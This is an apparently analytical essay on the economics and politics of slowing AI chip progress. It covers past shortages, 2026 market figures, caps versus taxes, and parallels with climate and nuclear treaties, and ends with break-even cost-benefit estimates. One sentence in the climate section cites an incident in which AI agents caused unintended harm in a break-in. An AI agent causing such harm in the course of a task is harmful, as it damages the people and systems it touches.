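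Chess is a good reason for caution in estimating how much progress depends on faster hardware. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in Thompson and colleagues' chess data, and IBM's Deep Blue needed special chips and a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But Thompson and colleagues also cite an experiment which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop, though nobody knew how to write such a program at the time.

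The oil estimate is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues wanted to study four companies but used only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's success rate kept jumping between 0% and 100%. They estimated that using up the easy drilling sites lowers the success rate by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew about 70% a year, which by their formula adds only 10 points. BP's success rate should therefore have fallen by about four points every year, a decline that could not last long. The method probably doesn't separate the effect of more computing from that of time very well.

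The protein result is based on only five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers checked reported how much computing power the researchers had used. Basing a policy on the exact figure would be unwise.

In *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), Neil Thompson studied how a change in chip design affected ordinary companies. In the mid-2000s, processors stopped getting much faster, and manufacturers began putting several on each chip instead. Software had to divide its work among them to benefit, and some companies' programs could do this better than others. Thompson found that the ability to exploit the new chips explained a substantial part of companies' productivity growth after 2005. Companies that depend on software written for ever-faster chips would therefore lose the most from a slowdown, though rewriting the software could reduce the loss.

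### The stakes in 2026

The chip industry is much larger now than when economists made most of these measurements. In December 2025, *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), from the industry's statistics organisation WSTS, put that year's sales at $772 billion. WSTS now forecasts sales of $1.8 trillion for 2026 and $2.6 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

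Those figures overstate the growth in what buyers get, because memory has become so expensive. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that memory revenue would rise from $220 billion to $837 billion in a year, while revenue from all other chips would rise from $589 billion to $718 billion. In April, it had forecast average price rises of 125% for DRAM, the working memory in computers, and 234% for flash, which stores files.

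Revenue is a poor measure of the harm that a slowdown would do, because a shortage hurts buyers but can raise the industry's revenue. A production cap could also leave chipmakers with higher revenue from fewer chips, as an oil cartel does for its members by limiting output. Chipmakers might therefore resist a cap less than they would resist a ban on research.

AI accounts for a large and growing share of chip revenue. Gartner's August forecast puts AI data centers at 36.5% of that revenue in 2026 and over 53% by 2030. The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026* (2026) puts generative AI chips at nearly half already, even though they make up less than 0.2% of chips shipped. The two sources probably count different products.

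AI spending has also become important to American growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), up from the government's first estimate of 3.4%. In that first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate and investment in software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

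Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth rate, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would be larger if American companies imported less of their equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also finds that imports make AI's net contribution to growth smaller than the headline investment figures suggest.

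The 0.73 points are a guide to the shock that a sudden ban on new AI chips might cause, but not to the ban's permanent cost. National accounts count the construction of a data center as output even if nobody finds a good use for the building. If construction stopped, the builders and the money would eventually go elsewhere. Some might go into housing, where investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter. Rainey attributes that fall to data centers crowding out home building. The adjustment could still involve a recession, especially if investors had borrowed heavily to build data centers they could no longer fill.

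The permanent cost depends on how much AI raises productivity. The evidence is still mixed, partly because productivity gains tend to come last. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a technology with many uses usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and then the gains appear in national statistics. Adoption is well under way, with 37% of American workers using generative AI in August 2025 (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*).

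Computers took a long time to raise measured productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Byrne and colleagues explain that computers were then too small a share of the country's capital to have much effect. Productivity growth doubled in 1995. A government that had frozen chip progress in 1987 because the statistics showed no benefit would have given up much of that boom. The weak evidence for productivity gains from AI is therefore not a good reason to think a slowdown would be cheap.

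A slowdown would save companies some money. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes an AI boom in which each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies have to keep buying to get the benefit. Byrne and colleagues put the depreciation of computer hardware at about 31% a year, much of it because newer machines make old ones obsolete. If chips stopped improving, companies could keep their equipment until it wore out. This saving would offset part of the loss, though not most of it, because companies buy new equipment only when they expect it to be worth more than it costs.

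### What happened after earlier shortages

Chip shortages are the best evidence of how quickly restricted supply affects prices. A shortage resembles a cap on production more than a freeze on research, because people can't get chips that engineers already know how to make.

In July 1993, an accident in Japan interrupted more than half of the world's supply of a resin used to seal chips in their packages. Memory prices on the open market rose sharply within weeks as buyers rushed to stock up. Other suppliers filled much of the gap, and the panic faded within months.

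The retail price of memory hardly fell between 1992 and 1995, but it had stopped falling before the accident, and booming sales of personal computers better explain most of the plateau. Progress then more than caught up, for reasons unrelated to the resin. Chip prices in general began to fall faster in 1995, which Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* attributes to fiercer competition that shortened the industry's product cycle from three years to two. Memory prices collapsed in 1996 when new factories produced more than people wanted.

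Hard drive prices doubled after the 2011 floods in Thailand and, by Branwen's figures in *Slowing Moore's Law*, did not then go back to falling as fast as before. By August 2014, the slower decline had delayed progress by about 15 months, in addition to the delay from the initial jump.

The floods probably caused the initial jump in prices but not all of the later stagnation. Mergers had weakened competition, and engineers were finding it harder to fit more data on a disk with the existing recording method. Prices might have departed from the old trend even without the floods.

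The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 began after carmakers cancelled chip orders at the start of the pandemic, while people working at home bought more computers. When demand for cars returned, chip factories had no spare capacity. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned in 2021, often because they lacked chips that cost only a few dollars. Used cars in the United States cost about 45% more in June 2021 than a year earlier, though the chip shortage was only one reason.

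The damage was large compared with the value of the missing chips, because a car can't leave the factory without them. Shortages of some chips lasted into 2023, but by then memory makers had too much stock and were cutting prices. The different chip markets didn't return to trend at the same time, and the AI boom soon changed demand so much that nobody can say where prices would have gone without the pandemic.

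Memory chips are in short supply in 2026, and no accident caused the shortage. EconoTimes reports that WSTS raised its semiconductor sales forecast mainly because of memory demand from AI infrastructure (*AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026). In April, Gartner expected no meaningful relief from high prices until late 2027.

A shortage of one component can absorb a very large increase in spending, and the memory shortage is already having a large effect on AI companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory will take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. After paying for memory, they would have $105 left in 2026 and $95 in 2027,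 so their spending on everything else would fall by almost a tenth even as their total spending grew by half.

If hardware progress was already slowing before a shortage, prices that fail to return to their old trend afterwards are weak evidence that the shortage had a lasting effect. The economist Kenneth Flamm found that price declines had slowed for memory, for Intel's processors and for custom chips from contract manufacturers. Byrne and colleagues thought part of the apparent slowdown was measurement error. The official index of processor prices barely fell in 2012, but they estimated with their own method that prices fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011.

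These shortages show that prices can rise by half or more within months when supply fails, but they aren't evidence that a temporary interruption does permanent harm. High prices normally end a shortage because they lead manufacturers to build more capacity. A government cap would forbid that, so its costs would last as long as the cap did and would grow with demand.

### Limiting AI chips or all chips

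A limit on AI chips alone would cost most people much less than a limit on all chips. In the short term, it could even help some of them. AI companies would buy less memory and use less of the advanced fabs' capacity, so phones, laptops and games consoles would probably get cheaper.

In the longer term, other buyers could lose too. AI now provides over a third of the industry's revenue and gives manufacturers a strong reason to pay for the next generation of fabs. Without that money, better transistors would arrive later for everyone. How much this matters depends on how different AI chips have become from ordinary chips. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) argued that deep learning and the end of Moore's law were splitting computing into specialised chips for particular uses. Such a split makes it easier to write a rule that covers only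 AI chips, but the same few companies still manufacture both kinds.

A freeze on manufacturing research can't be selective in this way, because the same improvements go into chips of every kind. The table compares who would probably gain and lose from each approach.

| Measure | Who would lose most | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI chips | AI companies, their investors and customers; chipmakers in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea | Buyers of phones, cars and other goods that compete with AI for memory |
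| Cap on all chips | Anyone who buys electronics, especially people with little money | Chipmakers that can charge more; owners of existing chips |
| Freeze on chip research | Future users of every kind of computer; companies that make chipmaking machines | Owners of existing equipment, which would stay useful for longer |

A cap on AI chips would be fairer than the alternatives because the losses would fall first on some of the world's richest companies. Ordinary people would bear some of the cost through pension funds, which own shares in those companies, and through higher prices for AI services. If AI companies couldn't buy enough chips to serve everyone, they would favour the customers who pay the most, and students or small businesses in poor countries would be priced out early.

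A limit on all chips is a much greater risk for poorer countries. *Slowing Moore's Law* warns that restrictions would probably stop the price of processing from falling below a certain level, which would hurt simple embedded processors and supplies to the developing world. Higher component prices affect cheap products most, including the phones that are many people's only computer and only way to bank. If a $100 phone contains $20 worth of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80 worth, a 125% rise in the price of memory makes the cheap phone cost 25% more and the expensive one only 10% more.

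A freeze on chip research would hurt phone buyers less at first, since factories could keep making today's phones at today's prices. But people who can't yet afford a smartphone would have to wait longer for prices to fall. They would also have little influence over the decision if the United States and China negotiated it between themselves.

Either kind of limit would slow medical research unless governments made exceptions, because much of that research, including work on protein shapes, now runs on AI chips. Delays to new treatments would also lead to deaths, and anyone fully assessing a slowdown has to weigh these against the lives it might save.

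Exceptions to limits on AI chips or large training runs look feasible for the kind of research that Thompson and colleagues studied. The largest protein model in their sample used about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a new model of that size, but its ban would start at models about 80 times larger. A government could let most such projects continue by reserving chips for them or approving their requests quickly. A freeze on chip research would not allow similar exceptions, because the better chips would never be developed.

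## Comparisons with climate policy and nuclear non-proliferation

Climate policy and nuclear non-proliferation are both attempts by governments to hold back a technology that many countries wanted. Efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions since the 1990s have had limited success, while efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1960s have had much more. Chips are like fossil fuels in that almost every industry uses them, and like nuclear weapons in that very few organisations can make the best chips.

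### How chips resemble carbon

A power company that burns coal pays for the coal but not for the warming it causes, so it burns more than it would if it had to pay for both. Economists call this unpaid harm to others an externality. If better chips raise the risk of an AI catastrophe, chipmakers and their customers don't pay for that risk either. Limiting carbon emissions or chip progress has immediate costs and delayed benefits, and a country that does nothing still benefits when others hold back.

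This temptation to free-ride is strongest for countries that contribute little to the problem. A country that causes 1% of emissions, and would suffer 1% of the damage, pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets 1% of the benefit. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it could noticeably lower the risk by itself and has less reason to free-ride than a typical emitter. Its main reason not to slow down is the rivalry with China.

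Limiting AI chips differs greatly from limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and some of the differences favour chip limits. Emissions come from more than a billion vehicles and countless furnaces, farms and power stations, whereas TSMC's fabs make nearly all leading AI chips. A government can also restrict chips without changing how people heat their homes.

Climate policy has a great advantage over limits on hardware progress because clean energy can replace fossil fuels. A country that switches from coal to solar power still gets electricity. Faster chips have no comparable substitute. The closest is a better algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of the limits because it would also advance AI.

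Climate policy makes progress even if some countries refuse to join. If countries responsible for 80% of emissions cut them in half, the world's emissions fall by 40%. With AI, a single developer outside the agreement might cause a catastrophe, although having fewer chips would slow that developer down.

Finally, scientists can measure warming and its damage, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show that AI agents can cause unintended harm, but nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from them. Climate negotiators have struggled to agree on emissions cuts even with decades of temperature records, and people negotiating limits on chips would have much weaker evidence.

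### What three agreements achieved

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China and India had no targets. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc. But Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that world emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, which adds up to about 50%.

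Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country makes a pledge, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, and after nine years at that rate they are about 8% lower than if the old trend had continued. When countries adopted the agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN's 2026 projections are 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges.

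The Paris Agreement did not cause all of that improvement. The UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) finds that climate policies have reduced emissions, but also that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, but keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C to a minimum would require a 45% cut. A chip agreement that worked as well as Paris would slow the growth of compute slightly and let each government decide by how much.

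The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did far better. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since eliminated about 99% of them. Every country has joined. A few chemical companies made most of these substances and were able to develop replacements. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and a fund to help them pay for it.

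China used the West's past pollution as a reason to reject limits under Kyoto, and *Slowing Moore's Law* predicts that it would make the same argument about fabs. A chip agreement could copy Montreal's concession by letting China catch up part of the way before its limits took effect. But extra time to build AI chips could defeat the agreement's purpose, whereas a few more years of refrigerator gas in poor countries did little damage to the ozone layer.

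Cutting emissions also looks cheaper than slowing chip improvement. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, puts the cost of limiting warming to 2°C at 1.3–2.7% of world output in 2050, and the cost of limiting it to 1.5°C at 2.6–4.2%. These figures leave out the benefits of avoiding climate damage, and world output would still at least double between 2020 and 2050. The 2°C path reduces yearly growth by 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points. Slowing chip improvement by about half would reduce it by 0.29 points in the United States, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. That is at least three times as much, and governments have struggled to accept even the smaller reduction.

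### A tax on compute or a cap

Most economists who study climate change would rather tax carbon than ban particular uses of it, because a tax lets each company find its own cheapest way to cut emissions. A government could also tax AI chips, and the tax would be easy to collect because so few companies make them. It could instead cap the number of chips sold and have companies bid for permits to buy them.

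With perfect information, the two would give the same result, since for any cap there is a tax that reduces purchases to that level. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know how costly the cuts will be. With a tax, the government knows the price but can't be sure how much people will cut. With a cap, it knows the quantity but can't be sure of the price. In the simplest version of his model:

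advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about costs, *c* is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and *b* is how steeply the benefit of each further cut falls. A tax is better than a cap if *c* is larger than *b*, but if *b* is larger, missing the right quantity does a lot of damage, so a cap is better.

For carbon, *b* is small. The carbon dioxide that people emit in a year is under 2% of everything they have emitted since 1850, so emitting somewhat too much in one year makes little difference. One year's output matters much more for AI chips, because factories now make almost as much computing power in a year as already exists. A government that set the tax too low could see the world's compute nearly double before it could correct the mistake. This is a good argument for a cap, and it would be decisive if anyone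 knew how much compute is dangerous. Because nobody does, the benefit of each further cut probably changes more gradually than it would near a known threshold.

A more practical problem with a tax is that demand for AI chips grows quickly. Suppose a tax doubles the price, and demand would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. The tax's effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices.

| Fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price | Fall in purchases when the price doubles | Time for growth to make up the difference |
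|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29% | 4.5 months |
| 1% | 50% | 9 months |
| 2% | 75% | 18 months |

AI companies have kept buying as memory prices have risen steeply in 2026, so the first row is probably closest for now. If so, a 100% tax would delay purchases by less than five months, after which they would grow as fast as before. To stop purchases from growing, the government would have to raise the tax steeply every year.

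The tax in the first row would at least raise money, about $140 billion a year at 2025 spending levels, which governments could spend on safety research or on compensating poorer countries. Under a cap, chipmakers would keep the extra revenue from higher prices unless the government auctioned the permits. Taxing chips is a sensible way to make AI companies pay for some of the risk they create, but it would not reliably produce a slowdown.

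### Leakage

Climate economists worry that if one country restricts emissions, factories will move to another. They measure this leakage as the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and others emit 30 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 30%.

The IPCC found no consistent evidence that existing emissions trading systems had caused significant leakage, and it attributes this partly to features that protect companies from foreign competition. This is only mildly reassuring for chips, because a limit strict enough to delay dangerous AI would have to hurt companies much more than those systems do.

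Leakage would also vary greatly between kinds of chip limit. A rule about who may own chips leaks almost completely while chips are scarce, because other buyers take the chips that barred buyers would have bought. A national ban on data centers leaks as fast as companies can build abroad. A cap on production at the leading fabs would leak very slowly, because no other fabs can make chips as good. Huawei's 2026 output provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. If a cap halved Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to make more than 13 times as many chips of its current quality to fill the gap.

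A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the risk from a chip may depend on who uses it. If leakage moves chips from a careful company to a reckless one, even 50% leakage could leave the world less safe than having no limit.

### Buying before the deadline

In 2008, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described how climate policy can backfire, an effect he later named the green paradox. If the owners of an oil field expect a high carbon tax in ten years, they have a reason to pump and sell more oil now. Announcing a strict future policy can therefore raise emissions now.

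Chip buyers would have a similar reason to stock up before a limit. When buyers stocked up after the 1993 resin accident, the price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes reports that large companies with long-term contracts escaped the worst of the price rise. The biggest AI companies would probably do best in a rush before a chip limit, so they would hold a larger share of the world's chips when the limit began.

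Hoarding would be especially tempting before a freeze on chip research, because better chips would no longer make the stockpile obsolete. But the leading fabs already run close to full capacity and take years to expand, so a limit announced a year ahead would mostly raise prices rather than output. A limit announced five years ahead might even slow production before it took effect, because unlike oil, which is already in the ground, future chips depend on new fabs. Each new fab has to earn back tens of billions of dollars, and investors won't pay for one that they expect a government to restrict.

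The green paradox is a bigger problem for limits on training. A company that expects a ban on large training runs can start its largest one immediately, using chips it already has. Governments could discourage this by applying the limit to models trained after the announcement. They should also avoid basing each company's quota on how many chips it owns when the limit starts, because companies would then buy more chips to get larger quotas.

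### A club of chipmaking countries

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed preventing free-riding through a "climate club" of countries that would all charge a minimum price for carbon and put a tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his model, agreements without penalties collapsed, leaving very small cuts in emissions, but a fairly low tariff was enough to persuade most countries to join.

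A country joins such a club if the penalty for staying out would hurt it more than the limit would. The penalty could be much heavier for chips than for carbon. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse to sell advanced chips, memory or chipmaking machines to any country that rejected the limit. A country like Brazil, which has no leading fabs, would get fewer AI chips than it wants if it joined, but almost none if it stayed out.

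The threat would work less well on China, because the United States already withholds most of these products. A club could instead offer to lift the export controls, but that would give China more of the products the club wants to limit. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

A chip club would also be harder to found than Nordhaus's climate club. His could begin with countries that cared about the climate and had little oil to sell, but a chip club would have to begin with the countries that earn the most from chips and so would lose the most from a limit. If those countries were willing, though, they could enforce the limit better than any group of countries could enforce one on carbon.

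### Weitzman on catastrophic tails

Weitzman thought the case for strong climate policy depended more on the small chance of far worse warming than on the average forecast, though that forecast is also bad. In 2009 he published a result he called the dismal theorem, which seems to imply that people should pay almost anything to reduce that chance.

An extra dollar matters more to someone who is poor. Under a common assumption, a person ten times poorer values it 100 times as much. To value a dollar saved for an uncertain future, economists multiply its value in each possible future by that future's probability and add up the results. The table shows this calculation for three levels of collapse. Each level is ten times less likely than the one before in the "fat tail" columns, and a thousand times less likely in the "thinner tail" columns.

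| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution | Thinner tail: probability | Thinner tail: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With the thinner tail, the extreme cases add little to the expected loss, but with the fat tail, each worse case adds more than the last and the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman argued that people have too little experience of extreme warming to know that its probability falls quickly, so the tail is probably fat. He took this to mean that cost-benefit analysis of climate change depends on how economists treat extremes they know very little about, not that anyone should spend an infinite amount.

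Nordhaus replied that the result holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. He noted that the same reasoning would apply to asteroids, engineered diseases and many other dangers, and no society can spend everything it has on each of them. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat tail isn't necessarily a stronger reason to act than a thin one.

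The case for worrying about AI does not depend on Weitzman's dismal theorem. Many people who want to slow AI down put the probability of catastrophe at several percent or more, which is too high to count as a remote tail risk. The theorem also fits extinction badly, because extinction would leave no desperately poor survivors to value an extra dollar. Slowing chip progress brings extreme risks of its own, such as a war over Taiwan, so the theorem taken literally would require any sacrifice both to slow chips and to avoid the war that slowing them might cause. Weitzman's more modest point, that calculations should include the worst cases, does apply, because those cases are the main reason for considering a slowdown.

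### The nuclear analogy

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Over 60 years later, only nine do. More than 30 countries have considered or begun a weapons programme, and most gave up. Berglas used the control of nuclear fuel as a model for controlling chips, because building a simple bomb is fairly easy with enough plutonium, but plutonium is hard to make.

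*Slowing Moore's Law* compares chip speed to the power of a country's nuclear bombs. If North Korea started with a 50-kiloton bomb and followed a nuclear Moore's law, doubling the power every 18 months, it would take 15 years to match the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of about 50 megatons. To continue, it would have to design bombs that neither superpower ever built. Countries that got the bomb late have mostly built crude ones, and Branwen concludes that cutting-edge technology is much easier to suppress than designs that are decades old.

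North Korea's nuclear tests have since weakened the example. Its first, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and its 2017 test probably yielded more than 100, so the power of its bombs doubled roughly every 20 months for 11 years. But North Korea was catching up with what the superpowers had achieved in the 1950s, which fits Branwen's conclusion well.

Crime and terrorism offer similar evidence. Drug gangs make heroin using a process more than a century old. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve gas from the 1930s, but its plan to make 1,000 copies of the AK-47 rifle produced only one working prototype. A secret group has no realistic chance of making a leading AI chip. But today's best chip will be an old design in 15 years, and Chinese fabs can already make chips that were near the frontier a few years ago.

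Online commenters thought Branwen's argument ignored the politics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so it served the interests of the world's most powerful countries. Many of the countries best able to build their own bombs were American allies already under American protection. A chip limit would immediately hurt every country that signed it, including those that only want to buy better computers. One commenter concluded that stopping Moore's law might be physically easier than stopping nuclear proliferation, but would be politically harder.

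This argument is strong against a freeze on all chip improvement but weaker against a cap on AI chips, since most countries own very few of them and a cap would not affect phones or cars. A cap would also let the United States keep its lead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep theirs. That might make a cap attractive to the US government, but China, which the treaty recognized as one of five nuclear powers, would be in second place under a cap.

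Branwen also uses nuclear history to predict what governments won't do. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the United States chose an arms race. The case for attacking fabs is weaker, so Branwen is almost certain that no country will ever bomb one to delay AI. This is too confident, because Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But governments have been willing to attack the facilities of weaker countries, not those of nuclear powers, and most leading fabs are in nuclear powers or in places they might fight over.

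### Public opinion

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC research center ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought it was developing too quickly. The poll has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

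Other polls had similar results. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 65% of respondents, and 66% of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two Republican figures may differ because of the questions' wording, so they don't show that Republicans changed their minds over the summer.

Competition with China, the main argument against slowing down, matters less to voters than to politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Asked to choose in another survey, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

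None of these questions mentioned chips or what a slowdown would cost. This matters because people often support climate action until they learn what it will cost them. In 2018, the French government dropped a planned fuel tax rise after weeks of mass protests, even though most French people worried about the climate. A limit on all chips would raise the price of phones and could provoke the same reaction, whereas most voters would notice little cost from a limit on AI chips alone.

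Limiting compute might even be popular locally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, and 31% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Opponents are probably more worried about electricity bills than extinction, but a politician who wanted to limit compute could use their support. The bigger obstacle is a lack of trust, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said neither party could do a good job of handling AI.

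### A precedent for each kind of limit

A cap on AI chip production is most like the Montreal Protocol, because in both cases a few companies make the product and member countries can refuse to trade with non-members. But AI chips have no equivalent of the substitutes that made it cheap to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, so a cap would probably meet much more resistance. A cap on every kind of chip would be more like the Kyoto Protocol, because it would impose costs on all industries and give countries a strong incentive to stay out.

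Export controls have a nuclear precedent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries that sold nuclear technology formed it after India tested a bomb in 1974, and they agreed to restrict sales of equipment that could help others make weapons. The group has slowed several programmes but didn't stop Pakistan or North Korea. Controls on chipmaking machines would probably have similar results.

A freeze on chip research resembles a ban on nuclear tests, because both stop countries from improving their technology but let them keep what they have. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never formally taken effect, yet in the following 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear bombs. The major powers found it easy to stop because they already had all the explosive power they could use. Chip buyers always want more computing power, so a research freeze would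 be much harder to maintain.

If better methods are the main worry, an older nuclear example is more useful. Grace describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Journals recorded who made a discovery first but withheld the details, so scientists could keep their work secret without losing credit. AI researchers could do the same, though their employers could still use what they found.

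The inspection system that supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match for limits on how people use chips. Nuclear inspectors let countries run power stations and check that no fuel goes missing. Chip inspectors would similarly let companies run AI models and check that nobody trains a forbidden one. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays roughly constant because it depends on physics, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling as methods improve. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, in line with the improvement in AI methods, 33 grams would be enough after five years.

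## Whether the benefits could justify the costs

Slowing chip progress would almost certainly cause losses, and its benefits are uncertain. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen warns that "poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills", so anyone proposing a slowdown would need "a very solid case indeed". Branwen doesn't claim to have one, and adds that even mathematical proofs contain mistakes fairly often, so legal and economic arguments must contain more.

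### The break-even test

A slowdown is worth its cost if:

cut in the probability of catastrophe × value of what a catastrophe would destroy > cost of the slowdown

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would make the slowdown worthwhile. It equals the cost of the slowdown divided by the value at stake.

Suppose a slowdown costs the world $10 trillion, and a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. If each life is valued at $1 million, the lives lost would be worth $8,200 trillion. To break even, the slowdown has to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.12 percentage points, or one chance in 820.

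Some people would also die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to invent. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology that would prevent a fifth of those deaths arrived a year later because of slower chips, 12 million more people would die. That is 0.15% of everyone alive, so the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points to save as many lives, in expectation, as would be lost.

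The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Cost of the slowdown | Value of a life | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1 million | 0.12 points |
| $20 trillion | $1 million | 0.24 points |
| $10 trillion | $10 million | 0.012 points |
| 12 million lives | All lives equal | 0.15 points |
| 60 million lives | All lives equal | 0.73 points |

The second row may be more realistic than the first. If halving the pace of chip improvement cost the United States 2.9% of its output by the tenth year, the losses over the decade would add up to about $4.8 trillion. The country produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide cost could be nearly $20 trillion. On the other hand, $1 million per life is a low value by American standards. US agencies use about $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worth their cost.

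A slowdown that cost $10 trillion and led to 12 million deaths would have to cut the risk by about 0.27 percentage points to be justified. Whether that is realistic depends on how dangerous AI is. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the slowdown would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the risk is only 0.2%, the slowdown would not be justified even if it made AI perfectly safe.

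The Stanford economist Charles Jones used similar reasoning to ask what society should pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of people. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In his model, the best share of income to spend on reducing AI risk, *s*, satisfies:

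*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

In Jones's model, the value of life is about 180 times a year's consumption. Even if the existential risk from AI is 1% and raising spending by 1% reduces that risk by only 0.01%, society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing it. Under Jones's main assumptions, society should spend 15.8% a year for ten years, without counting future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

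By Jones's figures, the American slowdown described above would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.13 percentage points. But he assumes that people spend the money on something that reduces the risk. A chip slowdown only provides time, and whether that reduces the risk depends on how people use it.

### If only people alive today count

When Bostrom argued against faster hardware in 2014, he gave great weight to future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and is much more favourable to speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

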